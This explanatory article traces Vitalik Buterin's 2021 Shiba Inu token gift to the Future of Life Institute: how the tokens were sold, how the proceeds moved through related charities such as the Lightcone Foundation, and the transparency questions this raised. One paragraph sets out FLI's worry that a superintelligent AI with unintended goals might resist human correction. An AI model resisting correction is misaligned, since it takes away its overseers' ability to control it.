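# The Future of Life Institute's Cryptocurrency Endowment and the Criticism of Its Lobbying

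## The institute, the gift and the 2024 reporting

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US charity that funds research and campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, chiefly artificial intelligence. Five people founded it in March 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and two researchers, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI digital tokens with a market value of $665.8 million. Press reports in March 2024 made the gift widely known. By then FLI was pressing lawmakers in Washington and Brussels to regulate AI, and people began to argue about whether that much money from Buterin should play a part in AI policy.

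FLI is a 501(c)(3) charity under US tax law, so its donors can deduct what they give. In exchange, it may do only limited lobbying and may not take part in election campaigns. Every year it files a Form 990, a public return that reports its income, spending, grants and lobbying. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page has the main figures from each of FLI's returns from 2014 to 2024.

### Before the gift

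For its first seven years, FLI was a small organization with famous supporters. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, to fund what FLI describes as the world's first academic grant program in AI safety. The first round awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. FLI also held conferences for academics and industry researchers in Puerto Rico in 2015 and 2019 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017. The Asilomar meeting produced a list of principles for AI development. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two eminent researchers who have since disagreed sharply about the dangers of AI, both signed it. FLI also campaigned against autonomous and nuclear weapons. It released *Slaughterbots*, a short film against autonomous weapons, in 2017, drafted a letter the next year calling for laws against them, and rallied scientists behind the UN treaty banning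 nuclear arms.

None of this took much money. In millions of dollars, FLI reported:

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 2015 | 2.11 | 1.70 | 0.58 |
| 2016 | 3.29 | 2.71 | 1.16 |
| 2017 | 2.30 | 1.95 | 1.51 |
| 2018 | 2.72 | 2.99 | 1.24 |
| 2019 | 2.38 | 1.28 | 2.35 |
| 2020 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 2.36 |
| 2021 | 670.53 | 16.07 | 537.06 |

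Contributions to FLI did not exceed $3.3 million in any year before 2021, so Musk's $10 million cannot have arrived in a single payment. The other money came in modest amounts from many people. The *Future of Life Institute* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good), counts about 1,500 donations between 2014 and December 2022. It also lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna started. Open Philanthropy gave general support of $100,000 in 2017, $250,000 in 2018, $100,000 in 2019 and $176,000 in 2020. The 2020 grant was more than a third of everything FLI reported receiving that year.

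In 2020 FLI spent $468,809 and ended the year with net assets of $2.36 million. It had not reported any salaries up to then. Spending was unusually low that year, so the 2015–2019 average of about $2.1 million a year is a fairer baseline for later growth. The contributions FLI received in 2021 were roughly fifty times its total income from all previous years, and the $46.2 million it spent in 2025 was more than twenty times its typical annual spending before the gift.

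### What FLI fears and what it asks for

The Future of Life Institute says its mission is to steer technology "towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks." It calls the worst of these risks "existential." *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) defines existential risks as events that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential.

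FLI's argument about AI risk starts from how companies build AI. Developers train a modern system on enormous amounts of data instead of writing out its behavior line by line, and they cannot fully explain or predict the result. People can usually catch and correct the mistakes of a system less capable than they are. FLI worries about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. If such a system had goals its makers did not intend, it might resist correction, and people might be unable to override it. FLI thinks competition makes this more likely, because a company that stops to test its system falls behind one that does not. A skeptic could doubt that superintelligence is near, that trained systems will have goals in any meaningful sense, or that control would fail all at once rather than in small ways that people could learn from.

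In a March 2023 open letter, FLI asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers would not. The signatories warned of "powerful digital minds" that even their creators could not "understand, predict, or reliably control." They included Musk, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also signed, though he was more concerned about machine-made propaganda than about extinction. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) that critics accused FLI of putting imagined apocalypses ahead of present harms such as racist or sexist bias in AI systems.

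The developers did not pause. In October 2025 FLI published a second and much stronger appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The 2023 letter had called first on the companies to pause for a limited time, whereas the prohibition had no end date and would need governments to enforce it. Aguirre, FLI's executive director, said at the time that superintelligence might be only one or two years away. In March 2026 a coalition of conservative, progressive and religious groups repeated the call in a declaration that FLI organized. The declaration also called for measures including compulsory safety tests before companies release AI products to consumers and criminal liability for executives responsible for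 catastrophic harm.

These are large requests of governments, and granting them would cost some very rich companies a lot of money, which is largely why people care who pays for the campaign.

### The gift

The tokens were Shiba Inu (SHIB), a cryptocurrency named after a breed of dog. SHIB is a memecoin, meaning that it is based on a joke or an image and its price depends on how much attention it gets. Its pseudonymous founder, Ryoshi, launched it in August 2020 and said he had given half of all the coins to Buterin. According to Fortune (2021), Ryoshi reasoned that the coin would "grow and survive" as long as Buterin did not sell. In 2021, Buterin began giving coins away to recipients including a Covid relief fund in India and FLI.

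The $665.8 million figure is a paper value, meaning the number of tokens multiplied by the latest market price, whether or not anyone could sell them all at that price. The realized value, which is the money FLI received when it sold the tokens, was lower. Nearly every headline about the gift has used the paper value.

On its *Finances* page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls the contribution "unconditional," names Buterin as its largest donor by far, and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Part of the gift now serves as what FLI calls "funds functioning as an endowment," an accounting term for money that a board chooses to invest and draw on over time, although no donor requires the board to keep it. The donor's terms restrict spending from a true endowment, but FLI's five directors decide how fast to spend this money.

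### What became news in March 2024

FLI publicly acknowledged the gift. It announced a $25 million grants program in July 2021, and Gilgallon credited the program to "the generosity of cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin and the Shiba Inu community." FLI used the same words in a separate announcement on its website. A year later it named its first class of Vitalik Buterin Fellows, doctoral students and other young researchers working on AI safety. CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Buterin had thanked the Shiba Inu community for making the fellowships possible. He was more forthcoming than usual about this gift. When he sent $5 million to Ukrainian relief in April 2022, he made no announcement, and Fortune (2022) found that the recipients had publicized the gifts.

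The size of the gift was much easier to miss. A reader of the 2021 announcement could have taken the $25 million program for most of the gift, though it was less than 4 percent of the full $665.8 million. FLI reported the full amount under contributions in its Form 990 for 2021, which anyone could look up once it was filed, but few people read charities' tax returns.

General news outlets still associated FLI with Musk, and for much of 2023, while the pause letter was making FLI famous, public discussion of its funding was largely about him rather than Buterin. Reuters put Musk's name in the headline of its 2023 story on the letter and described the Musk Foundation as a major donor. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in a survey of foundations' spending on AI, identified FLI by his $10 million gift. That gift was eight years old by then and amounted to about 1.5 percent of the paper value of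 Buterin's.

In late March 2024, Politico published a report by Brendan Bordelon under the headline "The little-known AI group that got $660 million." InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* profile, which dates from that May, cites the report for the size of Buterin's 2021 gift, $665.8 million in cryptocurrency, and for a criticism of FLI's policy proposals. The criticism was that FLI's proposed limits on open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify, would protect the largest technology companies by making it hard for start-ups to compete.

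InfluenceWatch is a project of the Capital Research Center, a conservative research group that investigates the funding of advocacy organizations, so its choice of critics deserves some caution. But FLI's own figures support the size of the gift. FLI reported contributions of $670.5 million for 2021, which fits a gift of $665.8 million and leaves less than $5 million from all other donors. InfluenceWatch also cites an item in Philanthropy News Digest, a news service for the charitable sector, titled "Future of Life Institute received $665 million in crypto."

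The 2021 gift became news in 2024 mostly because FLI had changed in between. In 2021 it was a little-known charity that paid less than $200,000 in salaries. By early 2024 it had organized the best-known open letter on AI, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had invited it to present its views on regulation to a group of senators. In Europe it had campaigned to bring general-purpose systems such as GPT-4 under the EU's AI Act. *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* had some 27,000 subscribers when Jones (2023) reported in it on the letter's reception, and it now has more than 70,000.

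Reporters had also begun to ask who was paying for AI policy work. In October 2023, Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* pointed readers to earlier Politico coverage of the growing influence of organizations tied to effective altruism on AI policy in the United States and Britain. A very large, little-noticed gift to one of the most visible campaigners was an obvious subject for reporters to cover next.

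Buterin's donation was still funding FLI in 2023 and 2024. InfluenceWatch took its 2023 figures from FLI's entry in the EU Transparency Register, a public list where organizations that seek to influence EU institutions declare their activity and funding. FLI reported income of $624,714 for that year, including $600,000 from one individual, and Buterin's donation covered the rest of its costs. In 2024, individual and new donors gave $85,000, while FLI spent about $17 million, according to an earlier version of its *Finances* page. Three years after Buterin made the gift, it was supporting FLI's policy staff while legislators were deciding what to do about AI.

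Others later widened the story from FLI to the whole field. By November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was arguing that donors had manufactured public distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) traced his argument to the research of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict AI regulation or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt attributes much of their money to a small circle of donors, and names Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted fraudster who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By this account, they have together put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. Any such total depends heavily on whether Buterin's tokens are valued on paper or at what FLI got for them. The donors named also have very different relationships with FLI. Tallinn sits on its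 board and votes on its positions, while Buterin does neither and became a critic of FLI in 2026.

The coverage mixes two objections to FLI's funding. One is that the money is suspect because of who gave it or what the donor stands to gain, for example because it came from a cryptocurrency fortune or from someone with a stake in how AI develops. The other is that the amount gives one group too much influence, whoever gave it. Many critics hold both, but the remedies differ. Finding other donors should satisfy a critic who objects only to the source, but not one who objects to the size. Because Buterin's gift was both very large and very unusual, it is hard to tell from the reaction alone which objection critics had in mind. The test is whether they would have objected to the same sum from another donor, or to a small sum from Buterin.

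## How the tokens were turned into dollars

The size of Buterin's gift depended on how much FLI could sell the tokens for, which nobody knew in May 2021. Buterin had not bought the tokens or asked for them. Anyone who knows the public address of a cryptocurrency wallet can send tokens to it, and the owner cannot refuse them. Malwa (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest* that Shiba Inu's makers sent Buterin about half the supply so they could advertise him as an owner. They hoped the association would make SHIB the next Dogecoin, the original dog-themed cryptocurrency.

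In the June 2021 *Vitalik Buterin* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Buterin said that Tellor, a smaller project, had already put about $50,000 of its tokens in his wallet at the end of 2020. When its supporters pointed to the wallet as proof that he backed them, he sold the tokens publicly.

Shiba Inu's makers, whether by luck or design, chose a wallet that Buterin could not easily open. He kept its private key, the secret number needed to move the funds, offline. To rebuild the key, he had to add two numbers written on separate pieces of paper. He had one with him, but the other was in Canada, and pandemic travel restrictions made it hard to get there. Some SHIB holders assumed he would never touch the coins, so they thought of the wallet as a "burn address," from which nobody can withdraw tokens, and considered half the supply permanently off the market.

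### May 2021

Dogecoin's price had shot up after Elon Musk began talking about it, and traders looked for another coin like it. By May 10, 2021, SHIB had a market value of more than $13 billion, according to Fridman. Buterin estimated that his own dog coins were worth about $7 billion on paper.

Vitalik Buterin did not expect the price of his dog coins to hold. He had earlier sold half of his Dogecoin for $4.3 million, and within hours its price had dropped from about seven cents to four. So he called his stepmother in Canada, who read him the number on a paper in his closet. He entered that number and a second one into a newly bought laptop, moved his own fortune to a safer wallet and started selling the dog coins.

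Buterin took payment in ether, Ethereum's currency, and gave much of it away. *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to Donate*, a post on the EA Forum, lists 13,292 ether for GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their cost-effectiveness, and 1,050 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. GiveWell's share came to about $50 million. The post credits effective altruists with encouraging him to sell and donate, though one of them, Greg Colbourn, was not sure they could claim credit.

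Buterin did not think he could easily sell much more himself, so he began giving the tokens to charities. On May 12 he sent 50 trillion SHIB, with a paper value of $1.2 billion, to CryptoRelief, the Covid relief fund in India. He sent a second batch to a group he declined to name in the June interview because he thought it wanted to make its own announcement. This was almost certainly FLI, which announced its $25 million grants program the following month. In 2026 he said he had split the tokens evenly between CryptoRelief and FLI.

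These two gifts were a small part of what Shiba Inu's makers had sent Buterin. He told Fridman that he had donated 20 percent of the coins and got rid of the other 80 percent. Fridman's figures were 10 percent donated and 90 percent "burned," or destroyed, which would make sense if Fridman did not know about the second batch.

SHIB's price fell 33 percent after the donation to India, as McGregor, Lau and Mukherji reported in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (2021). The fall cut the coin's market value by nearly $4 billion, to $7.6 billion. CoinDesk's *Vitalik's Regift of Unsolicited DOGE Knockoffs Sends Memecoin Prices Plunging* (2021) reported a drop of roughly 38 percent since Buterin started selling. Two other coins he gave away fell further, Akita Inu by 44 percent and Dogelon Mars by 57 percent. Ether also lost 10 percent over 24 hours, so a general decline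 may explain part of these losses.

CryptoRelief still held more than $1 billion of cryptocurrency when the price fell, so traders were reacting to Buterin's own sales and to the prospect of many more. Kris Marszalek, chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the market was too thin to absorb 50 trillion tokens and that the "real dollar amount is likely much lower" than the paper value.

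### Why a large holder gets less than the paper value

A holding's paper value is the number of tokens multiplied by the price of the latest trade, which may have been for a few hundred dollars. That trade doesn't show how many more tokens people would buy at the same price. This matters little for a small holding, but someone selling trillions of tokens will run out of buyers at the current price and have to accept less from the next ones.

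The effect can be calculated exactly on an automated exchange, where traders buy from and sell to a shared pool of two assets, taken here for simplicity to be tokens and dollars. Many of these exchanges have used the constant-product rule, under which the number of tokens in the pool multiplied by the number of dollars must stay the same after every trade, ignoring fees.

Suppose the pool holds x tokens and y dollars, so that the product is xy and the current price is y/x. Someone then sells s tokens into it. The pool now has x + s tokens, and to keep the product at xy it must have xy/(x + s) dollars. The seller receives the difference:

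y − xy/(x + s) = y·s/(x + s)

The paper value of those tokens was s·y/x. Dividing the money received by that value gives x/(x + s), the share of the paper value that the seller gets. This share shrinks as the sale grows relative to the pool, and no sale can bring in more than the y dollars the pool held at the start.

For a pool of 100 tokens and $100, where the price starts at $1, the results are:

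| Tokens sold | Paper value | Money received | Share of paper value | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 | $9.09 | 91% | $0.83 |
| 100 | $100 | $50.00 | 50% | $0.25 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $90.91 | 9% | less than $0.01 |

Selling 1,000 tokens instead of 10 brings in only ten times as much money, and it leaves the price below one cent.

Breaking the sale into pieces does not help by itself. A hundred sales of 10 tokens in a row also bring in $90.91. But if other traders buy the 10 tokens back after each sale, the pool returns to 100 tokens and $100, so each sale brings in $9.09 and all hundred bring in $909. A seller who might get very little of the paper value by selling quickly can therefore get most of it by waiting between sales, as long as new buyers keep arriving.

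On conventional exchanges such as Binance, people post offers to buy at different prices instead of trading against this formula. A large seller uses up the best offers and then has to accept worse ones, so waiting for new offers helps there too.

### What FLI got for its tokens

Buterin expected FLI to get between $10 million and $25 million, because there seemed to be little demand for SHIB. According to his 2026 account, which Malwa reports, FLI got roughly $500 million. That was about 75 percent of the $665.8 million paper value, compared with the 1.5 to 4 percent he had expected.

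Under the constant-product rule, a seller gets 75 percent of the tokens' paper value when selling a third as many tokens as the pool holds, and 4 percent when selling about 24 times as many as it holds.

Buterin may have been less sure of his estimate at the time than he later remembered. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, a few weeks after the gifts, he said he had "no idea" whether the price would crash after $1 million of sales or $10 million, or whether sales could raise as much as $200 million. The highest of these amounts is less than half of what he now says FLI received, so he does not seem to have intended to give the institute half a billion dollars.

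The market was much deeper than Buterin had feared. CoinDesk reported that traders exchanged more than $7 billion of SHIB in 24 hours around the time of the donation. FLI's $500 million would have been about 7 percent of that. Volume is a poor measure of how much selling a market can absorb, since the same money can change hands many times in a day, and this was an exceptional day. But with so much trading, someone selling over weeks had a good chance of finding new buyers. Buterin's decision to get rid of 80 percent of his coins probably helped too, because buyers no longer had to worry that he would sell them.

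How FLI carried out the sale is much less clear. The main figures in its 2021 tax return and Buterin's accounts of the gift don't include the exchanges or brokers it used, or the dates of its sales. In June 2021, Buterin said he was "impressed" by how much some of the charities had already got for their coins, and that he could have done better by talking more with traders. He did not mention FLI by name, but his comments suggest that experienced traders were involved and that the selling began within weeks. CryptoRelief had professionals working on its sale, and Buterin says CryptoRelief did about as well as FLI.

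Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute* page, which sets out the 2021 return line by line, lists only $78,046 in investment management fees. That would be a tiny commission on a sale of this size. FLI may have paid its traders out of the proceeds, or included their pay in the $1.5 million it reported for other professional services. By the end of the year it had $78.0 million in cash and savings and $335.0 million in securities that do not trade on public markets. If those securities were ordinary investments, FLI had converted most of the gift by then.

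### From $665.8 million to about $500 million

The headline figure comes from FLI's 2021 return, which reported $665,882,523 in noncash gifts. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 state that it records contributions at fair value when it receives them or when a donor promises them unconditionally. If FLI followed the same policy in 2021, it valued the tokens at the time of the gift and did not revise that figure when it later sold them for less. For a coin with a quoted price, fair value is in practice close to paper value.

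A few days could change that value by hundreds of millions of dollars. If CryptoRelief and FLI received equal numbers of tokens, CryptoRelief's were worth $1.2 billion on May 12 and FLI's $665.9 million on the date FLI used to value them. McGregor and colleagues reported that 50 trillion SHIB was a tenth of the coins available, and a tenth of the market value after the crash was $760 million. So FLI probably valued its half after most of the fall in price.

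FLI's assets changed as follows during 2021, in millions of dollars:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of the year | 2.4 |
| Gifts other than cash | +665.9 |
| Cash contributions | +4.6 |
| Investment income | +2.6 |
| Loss on asset sales | −123.6 |
| Spending | −16.1 |
| Other changes | +1.2 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | 537.1 |

The two kinds of gift add up to the $670.5 million in contributions that FLI reported. The loss of $123.6 million is the difference between what FLI received for the assets it sold and their recorded value. FLI had paid nothing for the tokens, so it was still hundreds of millions of dollars better off. The loss came both from FLI's own sales pushing the price down and from a wider fall in the market. Buterin recalled a "great crypto crash" a few days after many of his donations. The accounts do not separate the two effects.

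If FLI sold all its SHIB in 2021 and the whole loss came from those sales, it received $665.9 million minus $123.6 million, or $542.3 million. This is somewhat more than Buterin's figure of "roughly $500 million," possibly because FLI had not finished selling. Its year-end balance sheet includes $123.9 million of "other assets," which the return does not describe. The amount is close to the loss on sales, but these assets were property that FLI still held. If they were unsold tokens, FLI had raised only about $420 million by the end of 2021 and had the rest still to come. Buterin's figure lies between the two estimates, but it is a round number from someone who did not handle the sale, so there is little point in trying to match it more closely.

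### Why the headline figure was out of date by 2024

FLI lost more money on its investments in 2022. The record of income and spending that accompanies its *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023 shows a loss of $150.8 million, or 28 percent of what FLI had at the start of the year. ProPublica's figures show a smaller loss of $90.0 million because they count only assets that FLI sold. The other $60.8 million or so was a fall in the value of assets it had not sold.

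The accounts do not list the investments behind the $150.8 million loss in 2022. Some may have been leftover tokens, but FLI could also have sold every token in 2021 and then lost the money on whatever it bought with the proceeds. The 2022 loss is therefore weak evidence of how well FLI sold its SHIB, though it did reduce how much of the gift was left to spend. Over the two years FLI lost $274.4 million, or 41 percent of the value it had recorded for the gift.

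FLI also made $372.7 million in grants to other organizations in 2022. After the grants, the losses and its own running costs, its net assets had dropped from $537.1 million to $11.6 million. According to FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024, net assets were $1.2 million at the end of 2023 and $5.1 million at the end of 2024.

When the gift became news in March 2024, FLI itself held almost none of the money. FLI says it drew on its endowment to cover the gap between its income and spending in 2024. That gap was many times larger than FLI's net assets at the start of the year, so most of the endowment must have been held outside its own accounts. The endowment must also have been well below the headline figure of $665.8 million when it left FLI. Even if every dollar of the 2022 grants went into a reserve for FLI's later use, that reserve would have started at 56 percent of that figure.

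## Where the money is held and how it reaches the institute

FLI gave away nearly everything it had in 2022. At least half of that year's $372.7 million in grants went to two charities that FLI's own directors also run. One of them, the Lightcone Foundation, now supplies almost all of FLI's income. (It is a different organization from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum.) FLI therefore looks poor in its own accounts, though it can draw on a great deal of money. In millions of dollars:

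| Year | Total assets at year end | Net assets at year end | Received from Lightcone | Other contributions | Spending, including grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 537.2 | 537.1 | 0 | 670.53 | 16.1 |
| 2022 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 0 | 0.02 | 379.0 |
| 2023 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 4.25 | 0.62 | 16.3 |
| 2024 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 21.05 | 0.09 | 17.4 |
| 2025 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 45.20 | 0.04 | 46.2 |

At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held enough money to cover about a month of spending at that year's rate, a reserve that would alarm most charities. FLI can operate with so little because it can request more from Lightcone, where most of the people who receive its requests are also FLI directors.

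### The grants of 2022

Kindora, a commercial database of grant-makers, has a list of the grants on FLI's tax returns, but it dates almost all the recent ones to 2025, whenever FLI made them. Grantable, a similar database, counts five grants to US organizations in 2022 and four in 2023. Its figures imply a total of about $8.9 million for 2023, and only one way of dividing the nine misdated grants between the two years produces that total. It leaves these for 2022:

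| Recipient | Grant, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | 162.59 |
| Future of Life Foundation | 25.03 |
| Improve the News Foundation | 2.95 |
| Biocomplexity Survival Alliance | 1.11 |
| Good Ventures Foundation | 0.16 |
| Recipients not identified | 180.87 |
| Total | 372.71 |

Lightcone's first tax return, which the charity-data site Siviq reproduces, covers 2022. FLI's grant was its only contribution that year. About $112.6 million of the grant was publicly traded securities, and the other $50.0 million was presumably cash. Lightcone had no employees. After losing some money on investments and making one grant of $10 million, it ended the year with $147.7 million: $129.5 million in publicly traded securities, $11.6 million in private companies, $6.5 million in hedge funds and $100 in cash.

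The Future of Life Foundation, in Campbell, California, describes its work as research and grantmaking. The $25,025,000 from FLI made up all but about $11,000 of the foundation's 2022 income, according to Cause IQ, another charity database.

### The $180.9 million

These databases do not show where nearly half of the 2022 grants went. The obvious candidate is a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a sponsoring charity. The contributor permanently transfers legal ownership of the money to the sponsor but can recommend later grants from the account, and the sponsor nearly always agrees. Federal law sets no deadline for paying the money out. Sponsors publish lists of their grants without showing which account each came from, and they do not have to publish individual account balances.

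FLI and Lightcone both gave money to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of donor-advised funds. FLI gave $10 million in 2021, according to Intellispect, and Lightcone gave $10 million in 2022. Lightcone told the IRS, the US tax agency, that it had set up a donor-advised fund and "closely advises and monitors" what happens to the money.

FLI's annual reports give an "amount recommended" for each recipient, which is how people describe grants from a donor-advised fund. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists $1.86 million for FAR AI and $1.40 million for the Alignment Research Center, two US groups that study AI safety. Neither group is on Kindora's list of the grants FLI itself reported, so someone else probably paid them on FLI's recommendation.

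That is good evidence that FLI steers grants from money held elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the $180.9 million, because the $20 million already at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation could have paid for these grants and many others. The theory also has a problem, because FLI would have had to name a US sponsor in its tax return, as it did in 2021, and Kindora's list has no recipient of anything like that size.

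The money may have gone abroad. Charities report foreign grants by region and do not have to name the recipients publicly. In 2022 Lightcone listed Future of Life Institute Europe, a grantmaking body in Geneva, among its related organizations. A transfer to that body, or to a donor-advised fund outside the United States, would explain why the money is missing from the US lists, but this is a guess.

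FLI probably counts the $180.9 million as part of its endowment, wherever the money went. InfluenceWatch, citing FLI's entry in the EU Transparency Register, reported that FLI had converted most of Buterin's donation to an endowment. Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation together received only about 38 percent of the roughly $500 million that the tokens brought in, which is less than most of it. Adding the $180.9 million brings the share to 74 percent.

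### Who controls the charities

In 2022, Lightcone reported seven related organizations, which are legally separate bodies under shared control or with overlapping directors. They were FLI, the Future of Life Foundation, the Geneva body, the Improve the News Foundation, the Beneficial AI Foundation, the Civil Liberties Foundation and the Social AI Research Institute.

Lightcone had four directors that year: Tegmark, the president; his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the treasurer; Aguirre, the secretary; and Tallinn, who held no office. All four are also directors of FLI, whose fifth director is Krakovna. Lightcone counted only one of its directors as independent, almost certainly Tallinn, since FLI paid the other three in 2022. FLI counted two of its five as independent in 2024, according to Siviq. If Lightcone's board has not changed, four of FLI's five directors decide whether Lightcone pays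 FLI.

The charities also share costs. At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308, mostly for payroll and other expenses that FLI had paid on its behalf, and FLI owed the foundation $430,343 for consulting fees. Aguirre sat on both boards and on those of Lightcone, Wise Ancestors (a conservation group that FLI funds), the Windfall Trust and three other organizations with "Future of Life" in their names.

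Lightcone and FLI are both supporting organizations. US law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies for another status, and most charities qualify by getting enough of their money from the public. Private foundations pay tax on their investment income, generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets each year, and can do almost no lobbying. A supporting organization can avoid these rules without broad public support because it exists to support a public charity. The same people control a Type II supporting organization and the charity it supports.

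Lightcone and FLI both support a charity called the Future of Life Foundation. This arrangement is unusual because FLI is the oldest and best known of the three and gave the foundation its starting money, yet formally FLI exists to support it. The likely reason is Buterin's gift, which made up 99 percent of FLI's contributions in 2021. A charity with one donor that large may have trouble showing that it has broad public support.

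For 2024, FLI counted all $17.4 million of its spending as support for the Future of Life Foundation, on the grounds that the two have the same mission. Support in this sense does not necessarily mean money sent to the foundation.

### How the money comes back

Lightcone made its first payments to FLI as investments, which FLI sold as it needed cash. FLI recorded $4.25 million of donated investments in 2023 and $21.05 million in 2024, and Kindora lists grants from Lightcone to FLI in the same amounts. For 2025, FLI's accounts list $45,197,838 from Lightcone and $36,821 from everyone else. The accounts also report that one donor supplied 99 percent of FLI's revenue that year, and given these amounts, that donor must have been Lightcone.

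FLI leaves these payments out when it describes its income to the public. Its total contributions for 2023 were $4,874,714. Without Lightcone's $4.25 million, that is $624,714, the income FLI declared in the EU register. For 2024, FLI said it received $85,000 from individual and new donors, while its tax return shows contributions of $21.1 million.

The money from Lightcone is Buterin's gift coming back, so counting it as new income would count the gift twice. Adding up these charities' tax returns can lead to the same mistake. FLI reported $670.5 million of contributions in 2021, Lightcone reported $162.6 million in 2022, and FLI then reported another $70.5 million from Lightcone over three years. The total is about $904 million, although FLI's tokens brought in only about $500 million.

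A reader who sees an income of $85,000 and a reference to "our endowment" will naturally but wrongly assume that FLI holds the endowment itself.

### How long the money could last

Kindora puts Lightcone's assets at $174.4 million, apparently for the end of 2024, up from $147.7 million two years earlier. Over those two years Lightcone made $46.0 million in grants and received about $6.5 million more from FLI, so its investments probably gained around $66 million.

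Dividing $174.4 million by the $45.2 million that FLI received in 2025 gives 3.9 years from the end of 2024. This assumes that FLI goes on drawing the same amount, that Lightcone's investments earn nothing, that no new donor appears, and that Lightcone pays nobody else. The last assumption is wrong. In 2023 and 2024 Lightcone gave other bodies about $20.7 million, or $10.3 million a year, mainly the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Improve the News. Changing the assumptions moves the date by a year or so unless the unidentified $180.9 million is also available:

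| Assumptions | Yearly payments | Years from end of 2024 | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investment return, payments to FLI only | $45.2 million | 3.9 | Late 2028 |
| No investment return, other grants continue | $55.5 million | 3.1 | Early 2028 |
| 7% return, payments to FLI only | $45.2 million | 4.7 | 2029 |
| 7% return, other grants continue | $55.5 million | 3.7 | 2028 |
| No investment return, payments to FLI only, $180.9 million also available | $45.2 million | 7.9 | Late 2032 |

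The rows with a 7 percent return assume that payments go out at the end of each year. The last row assumes that nobody has spent or invested the $180.9 million since 2022, which is unlikely.

FLI's spending rate matters more than any of this. Its own grants to charities rose from $7.3 million in 2024 to $26.7 million in 2025, and its directors could cut them again. If FLI again drew $21.05 million a year, as it did in 2024, Lightcone's $174.4 million would last more than eight years even without investment returns.

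### Why it is not legally an endowment

A charity that wanted $174.4 million to last indefinitely might spend about 5 percent of it a year, or $8.7 million. FLI drew more than five times that in 2025. Buterin's terms don't prevent this. Under the model law that nearly every US state has adopted, money counts as an endowment only if the donor's terms stop the charity from spending all of it right away. FLI reported no donor restrictions on its assets at the end of 2021.

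Lightcone's first return complicates this a little, because it reported the whole $147.7 million as subject to donor restrictions. But the donor was FLI, not Buterin, and FLI may only have required Lightcone to use the money for the charities' shared mission. That would not oblige Lightcone to preserve the money.

The charities' tax returns do not fit well with FLI's description of the money. Form 990, the IRS's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2022), has a question on whether a charity holds endowments, either directly or through a related organization. The question covers endowments created by a board as well as those required by donors. Lightcone answered no for 2022. FLI answered no for 2024, a year in which it said on its website that its endowment had covered the gap between income and spending.

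FLI's directors may never have formally designated the money as an endowment, in which case the answer was right and FLI was using the word loosely on its website. FLI has since changed the wording to "funds functioning as an endowment," but the question covers those too. A charity that answers yes has to publish the endowment's balance, investment gains and spending for the current year and up to four earlier ones, which is much of what an outsider would want to know.

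### What an outsider could see, and when

One objection is that the money was hard to see, partly because returns are filed long after the year they cover. US charities whose financial year ends in December have until mid-May to file and can extend the deadline to mid-November. The Future of Life Foundation's return for 2022 reached the IRS on November 17, 2023, and Cause IQ added the figures on December 30. The IRS did not recognize Lightcone as tax-exempt until June 2023, according to Holdings' *Lightcone Foundation* page.

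So when FLI published its pause letter in March 2023, no public tax return yet showed that it had moved the money. In May 2024, InfluenceWatch's profile still listed FLI's assets as $537.1 million, the figure for 2021, although FLI had ended 2023 with $1.8 million.

Delay is only part of it, because no single document has the whole picture:

| Document | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
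| FLI's Form 990 | Spending, directors, senior pay, US grants, total received from related organizations | Names of donors and foreign recipients |
| Lightcone's Form 990 | Grants, directors, related organizations, types of investment | Individual investments, later use of money in a donor-advised fund |
| FLI's audited accounts for 2025 | Lightcone's name and the amount it paid, debts between the charities | Lightcone's own assets, names of the directors FLI paid |
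| FLI's *Finances* page | Buterin as largest donor, spending by category | Lightcone |
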